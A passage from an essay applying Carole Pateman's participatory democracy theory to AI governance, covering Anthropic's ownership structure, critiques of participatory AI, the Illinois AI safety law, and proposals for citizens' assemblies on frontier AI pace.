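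Sponsors also decide what the advice may be about. In Pateman's terms, decisions about a model's behaviour are closest to lower-level ones, while decisions about release dates, investment and the pace of development are higher-level. The comparison is loose, because rules for a chatbot that millions of people use matter far more than a shift rota. But companies have limited participation in much the same way as the managers she studied. Anthropic's project left out the company's governance, and the OpenAI assembly's moderators removed an objection to pursuing AI at all.

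Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, so it has had to disclose who holds the higher-level power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, however, the votes from their share split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes.

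The trust is meant to consist of independent experts with no financial interest in the company, who can hold it to its mission when that conflicts with profit. One of its five seats is empty, and the sitting trustees will choose who fills it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage. The trust's power also has no time limit. Pateman's objection to a government permanently in office seems to apply here, however well the trustees do the job.

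Employees other than the founders get a class of shares that lets them vote on a few matters, including one designated director of the four whom the trust appoints. If the board's nominating committee refuses to approve the trust's choice for that seat, or the trust's decision to remove that director without cause, the committee can put the question to the employees. 凤凰网 describes this as a check on the trust. It gives employees real power over one seat, but only after the committee and the trust have disagreed. A public constitution could change every answer Claude gives without affecting any of these arrangements.

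### Participation washing

The wider field of participatory AI has similar limits. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They distinguished between consulting people, including them, collaborating with them, and letting them own the decisions. Most projects did little more than consult people. Few gave them ownership, the category closest to what Pateman called full participation.

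In 2020, Mona Sloane and colleagues warned machine-learning researchers against "participation-washing", in which an organisation takes credit for involving a community while exploiting its labour or knowledge. This overlaps with pseudo-participation, but pseudo-participation requires that someone has already made the decision. A company engaged in participation-washing could start with an open mind, follow some of the advice it gets, and still use the exercise to look more democratic than it is. One sign would be that it publicises its consultation much more than it commits itself to the results. British Columbia had the opposite problem, because it held a referendum on its assembly's proposal with hardly any publicity.

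Pateman suspected that the new forms of participation could help prop up the legitimacy of the existing system in rich countries, because citizens who have discussed a decision are supposed to "own" it.

But consultation can improve a decision without giving the public any power. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias, which suggests as much. People who don't work in AI may also notice harms that its developers miss. Pateman accepts part of this defence. She wrote that consultation is better than no consultation, and praised a scheme in Bangalore that published residents' ratings of city services in report cards. Such measures can improve people's lives if governments act on them, and some give citizens practice in taking part. She objected to calling them participatory budgeting when residents had no say over the budget.

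Pateman's argument about practice is weaker for AI assemblies than for the cases she had in mind. Voting alone on a website teaches a person much less about self-government than a year of meetings. Porto Alegre tried an online version of its participatory budget in 2001. Elected representatives resisted it because they feared it would compete unfairly with people who had put time and work into their communities. Müller and Fedozzi report that participation fell from 593 people to 51 by 2003.

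### What would move a process towards full participation?

A sponsor could start by promising to explain how it responded to each recommendation. Pateman mentions that some citizens' juries already have contracts requiring the body that commissioned them to give an explanation. Such a promise would still allow only partial participation, but a company would find it harder to ignore the results quietly.

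A company could go further by agreeing to adopt whatever an assembly decides within a defined area, such as how its models discuss politics, subject to legal and safety limits the company sets beforehand. Participants would also need to choose some of the questions and meet regularly enough to check what happened to their earlier decisions. They would then have full participation in that area, much as the miners did in theirs, but like the miners they would have little control over the enterprise as a whole.

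To share the higher-level decisions, a company would have to change its own constitution. The Collective Intelligence Project's idea of giving a board seat to a collective process would be a step toward this, although the other directors could always outvote whoever held the seat. Since users could not all vote on every release, most people would take part by electing and removing directors, much as citizens of a large state choose their decision-makers.

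Workers fit her theory more directly. The staff of an AI company could elect some of its directors regularly instead of waiting for a dispute between the board and a trust. Staff already have informal influence. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had removed him then left. In Pateman's terms, the employees had influence without power, since they could press the board to reverse its decision but had no vote on it.

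That episode also suggests that employees may want faster growth than the public does, because they often own shares. A company governed by its workforce would still be making decisions for everyone else. Cole's guild socialism addressed this by giving consumers and localities their own bodies alongside the workers'. An AI company following him would need to share power with both its staff and the outsiders who live with its products.

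Many more people work in places that merely adopt AI, and Pateman's argument about learning through daily practice applies best there. The staff of a call centre, for example, could decide together which calls to hand over to a model and what the software may record about them. German law gives workers part of this power. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation committee settles the matter if they cannot agree. Workers have more than influence here because the employer cannot decide alone, but they have no comparable say over whether the firm should invest in AI.

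### An attempt at permanence

Most of these arrangements would last only as long as their sponsors wanted. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign supported by about thirty organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants to give the public a lasting place in international AI governance, with community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at its centre. In July 2026, it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. It then announced September workshops, online and in San Francisco and Washington, to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies.

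A regular slot for citizens in the Global Dialogue would meet Pateman's complaint that mini-publics vanish after reporting, and it would not depend on one company's goodwill. Communities that ran their own assemblies could also set their own questions. The Citizens' Track on AI wants community decisions about AI to be "informed by everyone who they affect", but people can inform a decision without having the final say. The Global Dialogue is a forum for governments and others, and it cannot order a company to delay a model. A regular slot would therefore give citizens partial participation in a body that itself has only influence. The campaign has no permanent home yet, and the organisation Connected by Data is its interim secretariat.

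## When representatives or experts should decide

Participation is not always worth its cost, and some decisions about AI depend on secrets or on skills that few people have.

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the political philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use. He would seek democratic control by making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, and would leave detailed choices, such as what data to train a model on, to developers and other experts.

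### Five objections to broad participation

Himmelreich's first argument, which Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) summarize and answer in *Beyond Participatory AI*, concerns legitimacy. He argues that people can demand a say in something that coerces them, affects their whole lives or draws them into a system of cooperation, as a state does, but that AI does none of these things by itself. For example, a court that uses software to help decide who gets bail was already coercive before it adopted the software.

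Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts have all adopted it. This stretches the idea of coercion, since nobody can opt out of the electricity grid either, yet few people want to vote on the design of a substation. Their better reply is that developers build values into a system, for example when they choose what counts as "fair", and that this choice can determine who gets a loan. Pateman's theory suggests a further reply, based on the authority structure instead of the technology. An employer who sets shifts by software is exercising authority over the staff, whether or not the software itself coerces anyone.

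Himmelreich also calls broad participation redundant because it overlaps with the institutions that already govern AI. A bank that uses a model to refuse loans, for example, must still obey anti-discrimination laws. But Maas and Moreno Inglés point out that existing rules leave participation largely to the developer. Under the recitals of the European Union's AI Act, providers should involve outside stakeholders "when relevant", and organisations that use high-risk systems "could" do so.

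They want the law to give participation "teeth" by requiring an independent person or body to join the design process, recommend whom to include and check what the developers did with the advice. Developers would have to disclose the advice and show how they used it, and participants could contest the result. That is much more than OpenAI promised its assembly in 2023. Because a legislature would have to pass such a law, the proposal is partly a case for using existing institutions better, as Himmelreich recommends.

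Participation also takes time and money and can produce worse decisions, and Himmelreich thinks its demands lead to injustice. Many of Porto Alegre's poorest residents, for example, could not afford to attend. Maas and Moreno Inglés would involve representative groups instead of everybody, and they think participation is worth these drawbacks if those groups get real power. Anthropic's project took little time and money, but by that standard it gave participants too little power to justify spending more.

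Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that seem plausible but are misconceptions. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but warn against dismissing it too early. Their warning applies to the objection about cost, which is a reason to be selective about which decisions go to an assembly but doesn't justify doing without assemblies altogether.

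Himmelreich also objects that broad participation is "morally myopic", because it creates oversights and moral problems of its own. A vote among a chatbot's users could easily ignore the people who labelled its training data. Maas and Moreno Inglés similarly complain that supporters of participatory AI often overlook more distant workers, such as those who mine the lithium that AI hardware needs. But the public's greater attention to disability in Anthropic's project suggests that experts have blind spots too. The best protection against both is probably legal rights that neither a vote nor a company can override.

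Finally, Himmelreich thinks participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it, because a majority can approve an unfair system. Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that unequal power is itself part of the injustice. People whom developers can consult or ignore as they please are like the subjects of a benevolent dictator, who have no guarantee that he will go on treating them well. This is why Maas and Moreno Inglés also want to explore other forms of ownership, such as cooperatives. Himmelreich is right that a share of power does not guarantee fair treatment, but people may reasonably want both.

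### What experts can and cannot settle

Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists who know what useful help would look like. They may also have to read answers from the model that nobody should publish. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues similarly that experts should diagnose technical incidents, because the work requires specialised knowledge and quick answers, and sharing the details could create new dangers. Citizens can understand technical questions if they have enough time, but they may not have it during an incident.

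Robert Dahl, whose theory of democracy Pateman attacked, faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. In a 1953 essay quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2016), he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he examined the case for handing such matters to "guardians", a small group with superior knowledge and the virtue to use it for the public good. That year he also adapted the argument for a lecture in Chile, published as *Las armas nucleares* (1985).

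Dahl thought the case for guardianship was strongest for nuclear weapons, because few policies are as complex and none could have consequences as great. But the main questions were moral as well as technical, including whether a nuclear war could ever be justified, whether it was acceptable to threaten one to prevent it, which targets were permissible, and when it would be better to surrender. Choosing "military" targets did not avoid the moral problem. In a 1962 war game run by the West German defence ministry, an attack on purely military targets killed a hypothetical 10 to 15 million people.

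Dahl argued that whether a risk is acceptable depends on how likely each outcome is, how good or bad it would be, and whether one cares more about getting the best result or avoiding the worst. Experts may know more about the likelihoods, but Dahl saw no reason to think they were better judges of the other two questions, and he suspected that their specialised work might even dull their moral sense.

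Suppose evaluators estimate that releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 50,000 people, and that the model would save 200 lives by improving medical care. On average, the release would lead to 50 deaths and save 200 lives. Someone who goes by averages would release the model, while someone who mainly wants to avoid a massacre would not. Better testing could change the estimates, but it could not show which of these people is right.

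Dahl acknowledged that the two kinds of judgement are hard to separate completely. Evaluators make a moral choice whenever they decide which dangers to test for or how strong the evidence must be before they raise an alarm. Secrecy also needs more scrutiny than it usually gets. Van Buuren argues in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that nuclear weapons conflict with democracy partly because of what they are and partly because of what people assume nuclear strategy requires. Likewise, an AI company has good reason to hide the answers to test questions about weapons, but not the level of risk it is willing to accept.

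### Legislators and auditors in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, relies on elected legislators and independent auditors. The act's main duties apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

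From 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor needs expertise in the safety of such models and checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

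The legislators themselves decided how much harm makes a risk catastrophic. In Illinois, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York set the casualty figure at 100 people. No test can show which number is right, so it makes sense to leave the choice to people whom voters can remove.

But developers still choose the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous. An auditor can find that a company has followed its framework without asking whether the framework accepts too much risk. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that policymakers are increasingly turning to evaluators who work on behalf of the companies they assess. In a more democratic version of the law, which Himmelreich might support, the legislature or a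 public agency would set and explain the thresholds.

### Who is entitled to a say?

Illinois legislators answer only to Illinois voters, but if they allow the release of a dangerous model, it could harm people everywhere. Americans also disagree about which of their representatives should decide. The Trump administration, for example, strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers.

Political theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the question of who is entitled to take part in a decision. A vote cannot settle this question, because someone would first have to decide who may vote.

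One common view is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have an equal say. For a widely used model, that could mean most of the world, including people who never use it but lose work because of it. A narrower view is that only people bound by the decision should have a say. Someone who freely chooses to use a chatbot would then have no claim to a vote on its rules, but a benefit claimant whose government makes her use it would, and so would the company's employees, who have to follow its orders.

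Pateman's theory fits the narrower answer better, because it starts from people who live under an authority structure. But she also counted a firm as political partly because of its effects on outsiders, which suggests the broader answer. The right group probably depends on the decision. Maas and Moreno Inglés similarly write that a medical system demands less than one with the reach of ChatGPT. Neither answer would justify consulting only Americans about a chatbot that people use worldwide, as the first projects with Anthropic and OpenAI did.

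### Deferring to people nobody elected

An assembly chosen by lot could include people from many countries without a world election. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, who wrote *Democracy without Shortcuts*, objects to letting such an assembly make the decision, because everyone else would have to defer to a few people whom they did not choose and cannot remove. At a round table published as Lafont, Mansbridge and Warren (2021), *The Contours of Participatory Democracy in the 21st Century*, she said that citizens already feel shut out because powerful groups bypass them. An assembly with the final say would bypass them too, even though its members were ordinary people.

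Lafont would use mini-publics to help the rest of the public. These groups could draw attention to problems, explain the options, and show politicians what people think after considering an issue. She gave the example of Ireland, where politicians were astonished to learn what the public thought.

In the same discussion, Mark Warren replied that people have to trust others with many decisions because they lack the time to make them all. He thought that mini-publics could earn this trust and represent other citizens, though he agreed that they were not enough for democracy by themselves. But it is hard for people to trust an assembly they have never heard of, and many British Columbians had not heard of theirs when they voted on its proposal.

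Lafont's objection also applies to the proposal that a company bind itself to an assembly's decisions. The members would gain power, but other users would have no more control than before. A referendum would give everyone a vote, but most voters would not have studied the question.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposed a global citizens' assembly on the pace of frontier AI. Tang is also a senior research fellow at the Collective Intelligence Project, so she is not a neutral judge of assemblies. The idea goes back to a 2023 article by Landemore, Sorota and Tang, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*.

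The essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) responds to calls for a slowdown from inside the industry. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress and promised independent evaluators lasting access to the company's systems, similar to what employees have. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within hours.

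Landemore and Tang think that such promises are not enough, because the labs fear one another, and so do the American and Chinese governments. They compare the situation to Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. Each hunter would rather share the stag than catch a hare alone, but will go for the hare if he expects someone else to leave.

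Some invented numbers show how this works for two labs. The table gives the value of each result to the first lab:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First lab slows down | 4 | 0 |
| First lab races | 3 | 2 |

If the first lab thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing down is better once *p* is above two-thirds, so anything that makes the rival's promise more believable can change the first lab's decision. But if racing ahead of a slower rival were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did. The labs would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance would not help. Landemore and Tang reject this model because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader, though a government that considers disaster unlikely may disagree.

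Landemore and Tang argue that reassurance requires both verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators could verify what a lab is doing. But if the labs bring in the evaluators and define the risk thresholds, a rival lab has little reason to trust the verdict, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and national governments.

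This is a good argument for an independent witness, but the witness need not be a group of ordinary citizens. Inspectors employed jointly by several governments might fill that role. The case for citizens is stronger if the assembly also decides how much risk is acceptable because, as Dahl argued, technical experts have no special claim to make that choice.

Independence would also be hard to achieve. An assembly of 100 people that matched the world's population would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. The US government might not trust the assembly to judge American labs, and the Chinese government might not let the Chinese members speak freely.

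Himmelreich's objections about legitimacy and redundancy are weakest here, because the pace of frontier AI could affect everyone and no world legislature exists to control it. Cost and speed are bigger problems. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay published shortly before, Landemore admitted that there might not be time to begin with assemblies around the world. She proposed starting with an online consultation through AI companies' chatbots, followed by online discussions between people, then local and national assemblies, and finally a global one.

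That would be fast, but it would make the process depend on the labs, and the September proposal calls for independence from them. Landemore acknowledges that chatbots are not neutral and relies on the later stages to correct for this. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* instead suggests that deliberation may be a way to slow things down just enough on purpose. That is a fair answer to the question of how fast AI should advance, but not to the question of what to do when a model has just escaped someone's control.

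Lafont's objection is more serious for a global assembly than for a local one. Billions of people would have to defer to the global assembly, and they could not vote out a world government that followed its advice. Landemore would add referendums where possible. In remarks published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang conceded that most people would not receive an invitation and said they would need other places to take part.

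The global principles Landemore has in mind would not legally bind anyone. She compares them to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. States that refused to cooperate might lose access to joint safety research or supplies of chips. In Pateman's terms, this arrangement would be partial participation.

### Dividing up the decisions

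Experts should test models for dangerous abilities and diagnose incidents. The main disagreement is over who should employ them. Illinois lets developers hire their own auditors, while Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators hired by labs can reassure anyone else. The state's emergency agency can already charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. If legislators allowed it, the agency could choose the auditors and pay them from similar fees.

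In an emergency, officials have to act. *What an AI citizens’ assembly should and should not decide* recommends that an assembly help set the limits of those officials' powers in advance and review their conduct afterwards. Himmelreich would presumably rely on legislatures and courts for both.

Developers can make most detailed choices about training AI, within rules set by legislators. Maas and Moreno Inglés would add their independent check on participation, because even a technical choice, such as how to define fairness, can settle a political question. Employees should share in their employer's decisions about adopting AI. They work under the employer's authority and already know the job, so Himmelreich's objections about legitimacy and the resources participation requires are weaker in this case.

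The authors disagree most about who should decide how much risk to accept. Himmelreich would leave the decision to more democratic public institutions. Lafont would let an assembly inform the public but not decide for it, while Landemore and Tang want a global assembly because a catastrophe would cross borders. Within a country, legislators have the best claim to decide for now, since they can enforce a limit and voters can remove them. An assembly could meet before they vote and publish the level of risk it would accept, so that legislators who chose a higher level would have to defend it at the next election.
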